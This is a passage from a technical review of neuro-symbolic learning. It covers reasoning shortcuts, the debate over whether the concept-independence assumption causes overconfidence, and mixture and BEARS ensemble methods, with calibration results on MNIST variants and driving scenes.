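The same reasoning applies to MNIST-EvenOdd, where a network that reads each digit separately has six consistent ways to read the even digits. The pair (0, 6) can be read as (0, 6), (1, 5), (2, 4), (3, 3), (4, 2) or (5, 1). Any two of these readings differ in both digits, so a factorised model cannot express doubt between them. Ordinary MNIST addition with a per-object encoder has a single valid map, so every confusion set contains one vector and there is no doubt to express.

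van Krieken and colleagues conclude that factorised models can be aware only in extremely rare cases, and that programs like the one in the fourth row are not meaningful in practice, because they amount to partial supervision of the concepts. A count supports them when the rule is the only source of information. If the network is unrestricted and every concept vector occurs in training, the confusion set of a vector contains all admissible vectors for its label. Theorem 7 then requires each label to have a single prime implicant, which is also the condition under which the semantic loss of a factorised model is convex. For a yes-or-no label over k concepts, only 2k + 2 rules qualify. Two of them give the same label to everything, and the others copy or negate one concept. That is 8 of the 256 possible rules for three concepts and 10 of the 65,536 for four.

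The theorems apply to whatever set of maps remains, however, and other evidence can shrink that set. Suppose someone labels the red lights in the driving data, which is easier than labelling every concept. In a scene without a red light, the label then determines whether there is a pedestrian, because the car stops only if there is one. In a scene with a red light, the label is "stop" either way, so the confusion set is {(1, 0), (1, 1)}. These two vectors differ in one concept, so a factorised model can be completely aware by being certain of the red light and undecided about the pedestrian. A model driving an ambulance that may ignore red lights needs to express this doubt.

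More informative labels have a similar effect. If a driver's log records "red light" whenever there is one, "pedestrian" when a pedestrian is the only reason to stop, and "go" otherwise, the admissible vectors for each entry form a cover. Both examples fit the paper's description of partial supervision, which is a realistic way to train these systems. The cases where a factorised model can express doubt are therefore more useful than the paper suggests, even if they are a tiny share of all rules.

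### Learning the mixture and choosing its weights

According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, the theorems "settle" whether independence limits neuro-symbolic systems. Van Krieken and colleagues prove a limit on what a factorised distribution can represent, so Marra and colleagues apply the result only to systems that impose the factorisation.

Neither theorem implies that a joint model will learn a mixture, and the semantic loss does not favour mixtures over single maps. The corresponding result in the 2024 paper equates the most uncertain perfect model with the most uncertain mixture of maps. It assumes a model that can express every mixture, and it applies only to the best such model, which training may not find. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf trained a joint model that fills in the concepts in several steps on their parity task, and it failed to learn XOR in 2 of 20 runs.

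Choosing a mixture involves a trade-off. Marconato and colleagues note that weights that raise the entropy for one true concept vector can lower it for another. Suppose three maps remain, and for each of three true vectors a different map disagrees with the other two. Doubt about a vector is greatest when the map that disagrees about it has weight one half. The three weights sum to one, so they cannot all be one half, and no mixture is maximally uncertain about all three vectors.

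Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf use a symmetry argument to justify an even split. If a group of relabelings leaves every label unchanged and can turn any vector in the confusion set into any other, they all preserve only the uniform distribution. They checked the proof in Lean. The resulting probabilities depend on which relabelings are allowed. If the only relabeling swaps the names "red light" and "pedestrian", a scene with just one hazard has two possible readings, and the pedestrian has probability 1/2. If any permutation of the three "stop" vectors is allowed, there are three readings, and the pedestrian has probability 2/3. The argument also covers only invertible relabelings, so it excludes the map that reads every hazard as a red light, which merges different states into one.

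They add that an even split is not exactly right when the data contain weak evidence for one reading over another. The readings may not be equally frequent on the road, even if the rule treats them symmetrically. If 90% of hazardous scenes contain only a red light and 10% only a pedestrian, an even split gives each concept a probability of 0.5, whereas the calibrated probabilities are 0.9 for the red light and 0.1 for the pedestrian. These frequencies can't be learned from labels that record only "stop" or "go", so whoever deploys the model has to supply them from elsewhere.

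## The dispute over whether independence causes the bias

The theorems on confusion sets establish which kinds of uncertainty a factorised model cannot express, but not that independence causes the overconfidence of trained systems. Faronius and Dos Martires deny that it does. In an April 2025 preprint, they argue that a misuse of the semantic loss causes the overconfidence van Krieken and colleagues had analysed a year earlier, and that independence helps learning. Van Krieken and colleagues replied at the field's main conference the same year with the confusion-set theorems and new experiments.

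### The experiment with violating examples

The objection concerns the data. In the 2024 simulation of the traffic light, the model had no way to determine which lamp was on, so any certainty it reached had to be arbitrary. Faronius and Dos Martires point out that neuro-symbolic classifiers normally learn from examples of every label, which for the traffic light means pairs of lamps that satisfy the rule and pairs that violate it.

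Faronius and Dos Martires trained two models in DeepProbLog on 3,200 pairs of MNIST images, where a 1 stands for a lit lamp and a 0 for an unlit one. Only one of the four lamp states violates the rule, so they oversampled that state to balance the labels. The factorised model had a separate convolutional network for each lamp, which saw only that lamp's image. The other model ran convolutional layers over both images, joined the results, and passed them through further layers to a softmax over the four lamp states. For each pair, it received a set of acceptable states as feedback, three if the pair satisfied the rule and one if it did not. The researchers trained 20 times and tracked the probabilities on 200 test pairs, 50 for each state.

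The factorised model came to give the correct state a high probability in all four cases. It had learned to read the digits, although its only feedback was whether the rule held. The softmax model recognised the violating pairs, but for all the others it gave most of the probability to the same one of the three acceptable states. This is the winner-take-all effect that Zombori and colleagues had described. The softmax model did much worse even though it can represent more distributions. Faronius and Dos Martires conclude that the restriction to independent concepts protected the factorised model.

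They then repeated the factorised runs without the violating pairs. This time the model answered "both lamps off" for every test pair, even when both lamps were lit. They had reproduced the bias, which they attributed to the missing examples.

*Independence is not the issue*, an earlier conference poster by Karlsson Faronius, Zuidberg dos Martires and De Raedt, had gone further and dropped independence. One network predicts the red lamp, and another predicts the green lamp given the state of the red one. Trained only on pairs that satisfied the rule, this dependent model also became certain. A factorised model did not become certain when the rule was false in 60% of cases. The poster concludes that the bias comes from a constraint that always holds, and that independence "has nothing to do with it".

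The poster does show that modelling dependence is not enough to remove the bias, but its dependent model had little chance to behave differently from the factorised one. Let r be the probability that the red lamp is on, and g the probability that the green lamp is on if the red one is. The forbidden state has probability r · g, so the loss is −log(1 − r · g), the same function as for the factorised model. The probability of green when red is off does not enter the loss, so this part of the model never trains, as Karlsson Faronius and colleagues note. Gradient descent therefore pushes r and g in the same way in both models.

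The two failures also have different explanations. The dependent model could have assigned probability one half to "only red" and one half to "only green" with zero loss, but training did not lead to that solution. The factorised model cannot represent that distribution.

### What the violating examples contribute

For a yes-or-no rule that holds with probability P, the training loss is −log P on an example that satisfies the rule and −log(1 − P) on one that violates it. The 2024 analysis uses only the −log P term, which Faronius and Dos Martires call a "truncated" version of the semantic loss that Xu and colleagues derived.

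The original definition does not support the charge. Xu and colleagues define the loss for one constraint and one vector of probabilities, with no term for violations. In their main experiments the constraint is that exactly one class is correct, which is true of every image, so no example could violate it. The term −log(1 − P) is the semantic loss for the opposite constraint, "both lamps on", which the implicant theorem also covers. The 2024 simulation and the 2025 experiment therefore use the same loss on different data.

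Faronius and Dos Martires have a stronger argument about semi-supervised learning, where the semantic loss only supplements an ordinary loss on labelled images. When Xu and colleagues trained a network with labels for 100 MNIST images, adding the semantic loss raised its accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38%. The labelled images fix what each class means, and every remaining image shows one digit, so a push towards certainty helps. That push would mislead the network only on a truly ambiguous image.

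Training pairs that violate the rule reduce the number of concept maps that fit the data. In the factorised model, each lamp's network can read the images of 0 and 1 in four ways, which makes 16 combinations. If all training pairs satisfy the rule, eight of these combinations fit, because they never report two lit lamps. One of the eight is correct. Another reads every image as "off", and the rerun ended with that one. A violating pair shows two 1s with both lamps lit, so each network must read a 1 as "on". Each network must then read a 0 next to a 1 as "off", which leaves only the correct combination.

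Examples that violate a rule do not always eliminate wrong readings of the digits. In XOR, every matching pair violates the rule "the digits differ", so any ordinary training set contains many violations, yet a model that reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 still fits every label.

The preprint also defines the bias formally, which it says the 2024 paper never did. A loss function and a model are *deterministically biased* if the model's probability converges to 0 or 1 as training continues. By this definition, the successful factorised model is biased too. When it sees a lit red lamp and an unlit green one, its probability for "only red" approaches 1, as it should. The definition also refers only to the loss and the model, although the successful and failed runs differed in their data.

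A more useful definition would call a model biased if it becomes certain of a concept that the input and the training data leave open. By this definition, the factorised model is unbiased on the full traffic light task but biased without the violating pairs. Van Krieken and colleagues had something like this in mind in the 2024 paper. They object to a model that decides which lamp is off without evidence, and they want the data to settle any preference among the admissible states.

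### One concept map or twenty-seven

Van Krieken and colleagues reply that Faronius and Dos Martires chose a task without reasoning shortcuts. If the labels determine the concepts, certainty is correct, and the task cannot show what independence does when the labels allow more than one concept assignment. The count above supports this, because a per-object encoder can fit the data with only one concept map when the data include violating pairs.

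The count is different for the softmax model because its network sees both images at once. To predict every label correctly, it must send a pair of lit lamps to (1, 1), the only vector that violates the rule. It can send each of the other three lamp states to any of the three vectors that satisfy the rule, which gives 3 · 3 · 3 = 27 maps. Three of these maps send all satisfying pairs to the same vector, as the softmax model did.

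Faronius and Dos Martires come close to this explanation. They compare the collapse to a reasoning shortcut and suggest that the labels were not specific enough to separate "only red" from "only green". But the same labels were specific enough for the factorised model, which also had a separate network for each image. A factorised network that received both images could represent all 27 maps, since each map is deterministic. The comparison therefore changed both the encoder and the independence assumption, so it does not show which one protected the factorised model.

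The reply includes a model that helps to separate them. It is *autoregressive*, meaning that it predicts the concepts one after another and each prediction can depend on the previous ones:

p(c₁, c₂ | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁)

Van Krieken and colleagues restricted the inputs to each factor of their model. It predicts the first digit from the first image alone, and the second digit from the second image, the value of the first digit, and a single number that the network computes from the first image. Both predictions use the same classifier. This model can express dependence, and it learned the traffic light digits as well as the factorised model did. When the researchers instead gave its classifier the features of both images, it became overconfident in a single state, as the softmax model had.

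| Traffic light task, all four lamp states in the data | Network reads each image mostly on its own | Network sees both images |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised | 1 valid map; learned the digits in both studies | 27 valid maps; neither study tested it |
| Joint | autoregressive; learned the digits | softmax, 27 valid maps; collapsed in both studies |

The table suggests that the encoder made the difference in this task, but the evidence is incomplete because nobody trained the factorised model that sees both images. The count of valid maps also does not fully explain the results. If the single number is enough to tell whether the first image is a 0 or a 1, the autoregressive model has five valid maps, including one in which the second lamp counts as lit only if both images show a 1. Training still found the correct map, probably because sharing the classifier makes the model more likely to read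 the same digit in the same way in both positions.

Marconato and colleagues note that a per-object encoder for driving scenes would need bounding boxes, either drawn by people, which are seldom available, or produced by an object detector, whose errors add noise. Without such boxes, a factorised model would lack the protection it had in the traffic light experiment.

### XOR and the choice of objective

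Van Krieken and colleagues tested independence where a shortcut exists, using XOR on pairs of MNIST digits. They trained a factorised model, along with the softmax and autoregressive models described above, on this task and the traffic light task. The factorised model applied one small convolutional network to both digits. They did not tune the training settings, and they averaged every result over 20 random seeds after five passes through the data.

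All 20 factorised runs on XOR learned to predict the labels, including the 11 that swapped 0 and 1. The network was highly confident in every run, so neither label accuracy nor confidence showed which runs had made the swap.

The researchers trained each model once with the semantic loss and once with the uniform target, which rewards an even split among the admissible vectors. The table gives results in percent, so a calibration error of 54.96 is 0.55 on a 0-to-1 scale.

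| Model and objective | Traffic light: digit accuracy | Traffic light: calibration error | XOR: digit accuracy | XOR: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised, semantic loss | 99.87 | 0.22 | 45.01 | 54.96 |
| Factorised, uniform target | 46.32 | 30.17 | 46.31 | 28.69 |
| Softmax, semantic loss | 69.32 | 29.74 | 53.55 | 45.03 |
| Softmax, uniform target | 75.73 | 0.77 | 45.61 | 6.62 |
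| Autoregressive, semantic loss | 99.91 | 0.09 | 45.00 | 54.97 |
| Autoregressive, uniform target | 88.83 | 14.98 | 50.99 | 10.24 |

Every model predicted more than 99.7% of the labels correctly on both tasks, except the factorised model with the uniform target. Its label accuracy was 70.58% on the traffic light task and 51.47% on XOR, the same as always predicting the more common label. Its digit accuracy of about 46% equals the share of 0s in the test data, as if it read every digit as a 0. Its calibration error on XOR is puzzling, because a network that gave 0 and 1 equal probability for every digit would have a calibration error of only about 4 points.

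With the semantic loss, all three models fail on XOR. The autoregressive model scores almost the same as the factorised one. Its average digit accuracy is 45.00, with a standard deviation of about 51, so it too was right in 9 runs and wrong in 11. Van Krieken and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that factorised models are more likely than joint ones to converge to a single reasoning shortcut. This experiment does not support the conjecture, since the autoregressive model could represent uncertainty but never did.

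With the uniform target, only the joint models improve. On XOR, the calibration error falls to 6.62 for the softmax model and 10.24 for the autoregressive model, and both still predict the labels. The factorised model no longer predicts the labels, because its uniform target does not depend on them.

The softmax model's good calibration on the traffic light reflects uncertainty about the digits more than success in identifying them. About 46% of the test digits are 0s, so roughly 21% of pairs show no lit lamp, 50% show one, and 29% show two. Suppose the model ignores the digits and gives each of the three admissible states probability 1/3 on every satisfying pair. Each lamp is then off with probability 2/3, so the model reads all these digits as "off". It would get about 75% of all digits right, close to the reported 75.73. About two thirds of the digits in satisfying pairs are 0s, so its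 confidence of 2/3 matches its accuracy on those pairs. It would be well calibrated without using the evidence that could have identified every digit.

The semantic loss also makes the same model overconfident. If a run settles on "neither lamp is on" for all satisfying pairs, its digit accuracy is again about 75%, and if it settles on one lit lamp, its accuracy is about 65%. The reported average of 69.32% lies between the two, as one would expect if different runs settled on different states.

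The formula implies that the uniform target also hurts the autoregressive model on the traffic light. Take a pair where the first lamp is off and the second is on. The target gives equal probability to the three admissible states. The first lamp is off in two of them, and the second lamp is on in one of those two. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives the second lamp a 1/2 chance of being on, conditional on the first being off, whatever the second image shows. The second lamp's total probability of being on is then 1/3, so the model predicts "off". About a quarter of the test pairs are of this kind, and the model gets one of their two digits wrong, so accuracy should fall by about 12 points, close to the measured drop of 11.

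Van Krieken and colleagues take the table to show that well-designed joint models can be aware of shortcuts and also solve tasks that have none. The autoregressive architecture can do both, but only with a different objective for each task. The semantic loss solves the traffic light task and fails on XOR, while the uniform target does well on XOR but misreads one traffic light digit in nine. Anyone training such a model therefore has to know in advance whether the task has shortcuts. With the softmax model, neither objective recovers the traffic light digits. Van Krieken and colleagues themselves say that architecture matters as much as expressiveness, and call the design of the autoregressive model "quite specific".

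### Independent choices in an expressive language

Faronius and Dos Martires also argue that a product of independent probabilities does not limit what DeepProbLog can express. DeepProbLog builds on a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation. In such a language, independent random choices and deterministic rules can together represent any probability distribution.

In the glare example, we can add one fact to the program, "the red lamp is the lit one", which is true with probability 1/2. We then add two rules, that the red lamp is on if the fact is true and that the green lamp is on if it is false. The program now gives "only red" and "only green" probability 1/2 each and excludes "both" and "neither". Its only random choice is one independent fact, but the two lamps are completely dependent.

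XOR allows a similar construction. A factorised network reads both digits as usual, and the program adds a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2. On heads, the concepts are the digits that the network read, and on tails, both are flipped. Flipping both digits never changes the label, so the network can still reach zero loss. For a pair of different digits, the program now gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of one half each, a distribution that no factorised model can express. The label does not depend on the coin, so training would not change the coin's probability even if it were adjustable.

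Van Krieken and colleagues do not think the argument answers their objection, because both examples change the original program. If the program and its facts stay fixed, as in benchmark comparisons, the program cannot represent some distributions, however powerful the network is.

The preprint does not contradict this. Faronius and Dos Martires write that languages with a finite vocabulary, which are not Turing-complete, cannot represent every distribution with independent choices. To do so, such a language would need either distributions with explicit dependence or unusual devices such as complex-valued probabilities. A benchmark program with a fixed list of concepts has much the same limitation.

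Adding facts also scales poorly. To represent every distribution over k yes-or-no concepts, one can give the first concept one fact, the second two (one for each value of the first), the third four, and so on, for a total of 2ᵏ − 1. Two lamps need three facts, as in the dependent model from the 2025 poster, but twenty concepts need more than a million. The coin in the XOR program requires far fewer facts, but it works only because the programmer already knows that swapping 0 and 1 preserves every label. In a real task, the programmer often lacks that knowledge.

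Marra and colleagues addressed the question in a November 2026 position paper that grew out of a workshop held the month before. They treat independence as a choice made for a particular model, and they apply the results on shortcuts only to systems that make this choice. They add that DeepProbLog's rules can make concepts depend on each other through shared causes, like the coin, or through conditional constructions, like the poster's second network. Other systems build dependence in directly. One architecture they cite learns which pairs of variables influence each other, and researchers have used it to design proteins.

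This assessment supports part of what each side claimed. It is based on the literature and includes no new experiments. Marra had also commented on a draft of the preprint, but the position paper cites only the reply.

### What the two sides agree on

The two groups largely agree on the experimental results. Both find that a factorised model becomes certain without grounds when its training data contain only satisfying examples, that it reads the traffic light correctly once violating examples determine the digits, and that a softmax over all concept vectors collapses on that task. Neither group disputes that a programmer can create dependence between concepts by adding random facts.

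The remaining disagreement is over how widely these findings apply. Faronius and Dos Martires list reasoning shortcuts among the real difficulties of neuro-symbolic learning and conclude that independence is not one of them. Van Krieken and colleagues hold that the two problems cannot be separated, because a factorised model cannot represent uncertainty between shortcuts. On tasks like XOR the evidence favours van Krieken and colleagues, since a proof covers every factorised network and changing the training data would not help unless it added new information. The broader claim that independence makes trained models overconfident has weaker support. With the ordinary semantic loss, the autoregressive model was as overconfident as the factorised one, so on such tasks independence is sufficient to cause overconfidence but not necessary.

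The two sides also differ on which tasks are typical. Faronius and Dos Martires regard the traffic light with both labels as the normal use of these systems and the 2024 setting as a misapplication. Van Krieken and colleagues consider the traffic light an exception because one of its labels reveals the concepts. Both groups tested their views on pairs of 0s and 1s, so their experiments cannot show how common either situation is in practice.

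Neither study used ambiguous inputs, although the original example was a traffic light that the model could not read. Van Krieken and colleagues suggest benchmarks in which part of the scene is hidden, where a factorised model could be wrong even if it had learned every concept correctly.

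## Averaging several factorised models

The softmax and autoregressive models drop the independence assumption within a single network. Another option is to train several factorised networks and average their predictions. The concepts are independent under each network's distribution, but generally dependent under the average.

For an XOR input showing a 0 and then a 1, a factorised model that reads the digits correctly puts all its probability on (0, 1), and one that swaps them puts it all on (1, 0). Their equal average gives each of these pairs probability 1/2 and the other two pairs none, which no single factorised model can do. The digits are dependent in the average because the first digit identifies which model the pair came from, and therefore determines the second digit.

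In general, a *mixture* of K factorised models has the form

p(c | x) = λ₁ · p₁(c | x) + … + λ_K · p_K(c | x)

where the weights λ are not negative and add up to 1. As with mixtures of concept maps, the loss is zero only if every component with a positive weight has zero loss. By the implicant theorem, the certain concepts of each such component must form an implicant.

### How many components a mixture needs

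In an appendix to their 2024 paper, van Krieken and colleagues proved that two components are enough to make the zero-loss set connected. A mixture can start with all its weight on one zero-loss model and shift it gradually to another, and the label's probability stays at 1 throughout. In XOR, a mixture can thus move from (0, 1) to (1, 0) at zero loss, whereas a single factorised model must cross a line where the loss is at least 0.69.

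A connected set can still leave out most of the admissible beliefs. For the label 3 in digit addition, mixtures of two components reach only the edges of the tetrahedron of zero-loss distributions, and reaching the interior takes four components. Theorem D.4 in the appendix gives the general count. A set of prime implicants *covers* a constraint if every admissible vector agrees with at least one of them. To give every admissible vector some probability, a zero-loss mixture needs at least as many components as there are prime implicants in the smallest cover.

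| Constraint | Admissible vectors | Components needed |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light, rule holds | 3 | 2 |
| "Stop", with six possible hazards | 63 | 6 |
| Two digits that sum to 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Two two-digit numbers that sum to 99 | 100 | 100 |

The traffic light is a favourable case for mixtures, because an equal average of two factorised models can give each of the three allowed states probability 1/3. One model gives the red lamp probability 0 of being on and the green lamp probability 2/3, and the other swaps these probabilities.

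Mixtures are especially inefficient for addition, because each admissible vector is its own prime implicant and needs its own component. There are 10ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers that sum to a row of n nines, so the number of components grows exponentially with n. Each component also needs a full set of concept probabilities. With 20 yes-or-no variables for two digits, a mixture for the sum 9 has 10 × 21 = 210 parameters, including the weights, whereas a direct distribution over the ten pairs needs only ten. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that mixtures are not, in general, an efficient way to express uncertainty.

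Giving every vector some probability is also easier than representing every distribution over them. Six components cover the 63 vectors of the "stop" rule in the table, but they have only 6 × 7 = 42 adjustable numbers, and representing every distribution over 63 vectors takes at least nine components. One component per admissible vector is always enough. (The start of the appendix claims that one per prime implicant is enough, which is wrong. The rule "the first of three concepts is on" has a single prime implicant, but no single factorised model can put one half on (1, 0, 0) and one half on (1, 1, 1).)

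### Mixing whole concept maps

These counts apply to a model that must be able to express uncertainty over all the admissible vectors of an input. Shortcut awareness requires less, because it concerns only the vectors that valid concept maps assign to the input. Suppose the task is to add two-digit numbers, a network reads them one digit at a time with shared weights, and the training data contain every combination. Then only the correct map fits the labels, so a single network is enough, even though the sum 99 has 100 admissible vectors.

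For XOR with a shared per-object encoder, two maps are valid, so two networks are enough for every image in the data. MNIST-EvenOdd has 36 valid maps, but six networks are enough for the training pairs. If no two networks share a reading of the even digits or of the odd digits, their average is spread evenly over all six readings of every pair.

The networks must actually learn different maps, however, and the semantic loss gives them no reason to.

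### The BEARS objective

Marconato and colleagues designed BEARS ("be aware of reasoning shortcuts") to make the networks differ. Their objective is to maximise the entropy H(C | G) among models that fit the labels perfectly. This entropy depends on the true concepts G, so computing it directly requires concept labels.

Proposition 3 of their paper avoids the problem. If each member of an ensemble follows one valid concept map, and each image has only one true concept vector, then the average prediction is the same for all images with the same true concepts. The entropy given the true concepts therefore equals the entropy given the image, which one can compute without labels. According to the same proposition, an ensemble no larger than the number of valid maps can reach the maximum.

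Write p̄ for the weighted average of the members. Its entropy on an image splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = Σ λᵢ · [ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) + H(pᵢ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a member from the average, and H(pᵢ) is the member's entropy. In XOR, a factorised member that fits the labels has zero entropy, so all of the ensemble's entropy comes from disagreement between members. If the correct map and the swap have equal weight, each divergence is log 2, and so is the ensemble's entropy.

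### Training the members in turn

Optimising all members and weights together would be expensive, so BEARS fixes equal weights and trains one network at a time, each from a different random seed. The first member learns from the labels alone or with the entropy term below. Member t then maximises

log p_t(y | x) + γ₁ · KL(p_t ‖ average of members 1 to t) + γ₂ · H(p_t)

on the training examples, while the earlier members stay fixed. The first term rewards correct labels, the second disagreement with the earlier members, and the third uncertainty within the new member. The average includes the new member, so the divergence can never exceed log t. The implementation divides it by log t, and the entropy by its own maximum, to keep the scales comparable.

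MNIST-Half, one of the paper's data sets, uses the digits 0 to 4, and its training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. To get these sums right, a network that reads one digit at a time must read 0 and 1 correctly, but it can read 2, 3 and 4 in three ways: as 2, 3 and 4; as 3, 2 and 3; or as 4, 1 and 2.

Suppose every member fits the labels and makes deterministic predictions. On the pair (2, 3), the second member gains nothing from the diversity term if it repeats the first member's map, and log 2 ≈ 0.69 if it picks another. The third gains log 3 ≈ 1.10 from the remaining map, but only 0.41 if it repeats one of the first two. The fourth has to repeat a map, and it gains the same amount whichever one it repeats. The fifth gains more from a map that only one member has used. An ideal run with five members ends with the three maps in the proportion 2 : 2 : 1, and all members agree on 0 and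 1.

To make a prediction, one averages the members' distributions over whole concept vectors:

p(c | x) = (1/K) · Σ pᵢ(c | x)

Averaging the separate digit probabilities before multiplying them would give another factorised distribution, and in XOR the label's probability would fall to one half.

### Calibration on the digit tasks

Marconato and colleagues tested BEARS with DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, and averaged the results over five seeds. They compared it with four general methods for reducing overconfidence. Monte Carlo dropout averages one network's predictions over several runs, each with some neurons randomly switched off. The Laplace approximation samples weights from a normal distribution around the trained ones. Probabilistic concept bottleneck models predict a normal distribution for each concept instead of a single score. Deep ensembles average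 several networks trained from different starting points, but don't reward them for disagreeing about concepts as BEARS does.

The table gives calibration errors on MNIST-Half, for the sums in the training data and for all other sums of the same digits.

| Method | Concepts, training sums | Concepts, other sums | Labels, training sums | Labels, other sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
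| with Laplace | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| with BEARS | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Semantic loss | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| with Laplace | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| with BEARS | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| with Laplace | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| with BEARS | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

BEARS lowered the concept error by about 42 points on average, compared with about 10 for the next best method, the Laplace approximation. Dropout barely changed the error. Deep ensembles, which also used five networks, lowered DeepProbLog's concept error only from 0.69 to 0.64, which suggests that most independently trained networks had learned the same map.

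BEARS improved calibration but not digit accuracy. Label accuracy on the training sums was 98% or 99% for every method, and digit accuracy was 42% or 43%, with or without BEARS. On the other sums, digit accuracy was 39% and label accuracy was at most 8%. These results are consistent with networks that read the 0s and 1s correctly and misread all other digits. If every pair occurs equally often in both orders, 0s and 1s make up 6 of every 14 digits in the training sums (43%) and 14 of every 36 in the others (39%).

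The same arithmetic casts doubt on some of the calibration errors. A model that is always certain and reads 43% of the digits correctly should have an error of 0.57, not 0.69. At 39% accuracy, the error should be 0.61, not 0.87. An error of 0.87 would require the model to be certain about the digits it misreads and only about 33% confident in those it reads correctly, so a measurement fault is more likely. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) use BEARS as a baseline in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, and they recomputed the baseline results after finding bugs in the metric code of BEARS and of RSBench, a benchmark suite for reasoning shortcuts. The exact values in the table may therefore be unreliable, although the gap between BEARS and the other methods is large.

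BEARS was also the only method whose uncertainty clearly followed the structure of the shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues measured how unsure each model was, for each digit value, about whether an image showed that value. BEARS was unsure about every value except 0, while the competitors were largely overconfident. Every valid map reads an image of a 1 correctly, but one of the three also reads a 3 as a 1, so a model that mixes the maps should be unsure whether a 3 is a 1. No valid map reads another digit as 0, so this uncertainty does not arise for 0.

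On MNIST-EvenOdd, BEARS reduced the concept error from 0.81 to 0.25 for DeepProbLog, from 0.82 to 0.34 for the semantic loss and from 0.64 to 0.11 for Logic Tensor Networks. DeepProbLog's label accuracy was only 71% alone and rose to 93% with BEARS, so averaging may have corrected poor fits as well as representing uncertainty between good ones. However, DeepProbLog's label calibration error rose from 0.11 to 0.21.

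### Driving scenes and choosing what to label

For the driving scenes of BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues tested only DeepProbLog, because it was the only one of the three systems whose predictions are guaranteed to obey the rules. They used 20 members instead of five because the task has many more shortcuts.

| Method | Concept error, mean of 21 concepts | Forward and stop | Right | Left | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
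|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| with deep ensembles | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| with probabilistic concepts | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| with BEARS | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

BEARS had the lowest error in every column, but it lowered the action score by two points. Although its errors for the three groups of concepts were small, the mean error over the 21 concepts, measured one at a time, was still 0.58. A user therefore could not trust the stated confidence for a single concept such as "pedestrian".

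The confidence can still help decide what to label. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a version of Kandinsky patterns, where each example has three images, each with three coloured shapes. The model must decide whether the third image follows the same pattern as the first two, such as "all the same colour". The rules treat all colours alike and all shapes alike, so a network can permute them freely, or even confuse colours with shapes.

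The researchers first labelled ten red squares. In each later round, they revealed the shape and colour of the ten objects with the highest entropy, computed from the average prediction of a five-member ensemble. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 such queries. Plain DeepProbLog, choosing by its own entropy, did no better than choosing objects at random, and both levelled off at about 75%. When a model is certain of its mistakes, its entropy is low on them and can't be used to find the labels that would correct them.

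### Costs and missing guarantees

Every member is a separate network, and later members take longer to train because each must be compared with the earlier ones. On MNIST-Half, a training step for the fifth member took six to nine times as long as one for the plain system. Marconato and colleagues write that training time grows linearly with the size of the ensemble, which holds if the earlier members' predictions are stored. If they are recomputed while training each new member, as in the published algorithm, the number of network evaluations grows with the square of the ensemble size.

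The diversity term adds computation. The average of the members is not a product, so its logarithm does not split into one term per concept, and the exact divergence is a sum over concept vectors. The label probability must also be computed for each member, and van Krieken and colleagues name the knowledge compilation this requires as an obstacle to scaling mixtures to large problems.

The weights γ₁ and γ₂ need tuning for each system and task. If they are too small, the members converge to the same shortcut, and if they are too large, the members differ but predict the labels less well. The researchers chose γ₁ by label fit and diversity on validation data, so the tuning does not require concept labels. The chosen values ranged from 0.01 for DeepProbLog on Kandinsky to 5 for the semantic loss on the digit tasks.

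Proposition 3 guarantees that a suitable ensemble exists, but not that sequential training finds it. BDD-OIA has so many valid maps that 20 members can cover only some of them. Marconato and colleagues argue that a few members are enough if they disagree about the right concepts, and recommend five to ten. But all members may agree on a concept and still be wrong. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues propose using disagreement between networks to test for shortcuts when concept labels are missing, and note that agreement does not rule shortcuts out.

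Equal weights do not make the resulting probabilities correct either. In the ideal run on MNIST-Half, the three maps have weights 2 : 2 : 1 only because five members cannot be split evenly among them. If only one member has the correct map, the ensemble misclassifies every 2, 3 and 4 with a confidence of 0.4. Its calibration error on the training sums is then 0.4 × 8/14, or about 0.23, even though it contains every valid map.

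### Later tests

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf tested a variant of BEARS with five members on their parity version of XOR. When they strongly encouraged diversity, the calibration error ranged from 0.097 to 0.314 over four repetitions, so a single good run would have been misleading. Their variant measures each new member's divergence from the average of the previous members only. Because that average leaves out the new member, the new member can increase the divergence without limit by predicting vectors that the others exclude. This may make the instability worse than in the original method.

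They also found that larger ensembles did not solve the problem. An ordinary ensemble of 20 networks had a calibration error of 0.532 per concept, about what would result if slightly more than half the networks had learned the swapped reading. The error fell to 0.084 when the researchers used the true concepts to balance the ensemble between the two readings, but BEARS is meant to work without those labels.

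Song and Hoehndorf used BEARS as a baseline for learning correct concepts on MNIST-Half, ordinary digit addition, a logic task and a subset of BDD-OIA. They ran it with three members, which gives it three times as many parameters as the other methods, and with one member to make the sizes comparable. With one member, the method reduces to ordinary training with an optional entropy term. Even with three members, they took the predicted concepts from the most probable vector of a single member. This is a reasonable way to compare concept accuracy, but it discards the average, the only part of BEARS that can represent uncertainty between maps.

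## Models of the joint concept distribution

BEARS obtains a dependent concept distribution by averaging networks that each assume independence. A single network can also output a dependent distribution. The table compares the main ways to do this, listing how many numbers the network must output for 20 yes-or-no concepts and how the probability of the label is computed.

| Model | Outputs for 20 concepts | Label probability |
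|---|---|---|
| Factorised | 20 | one pass through a compiled circuit |
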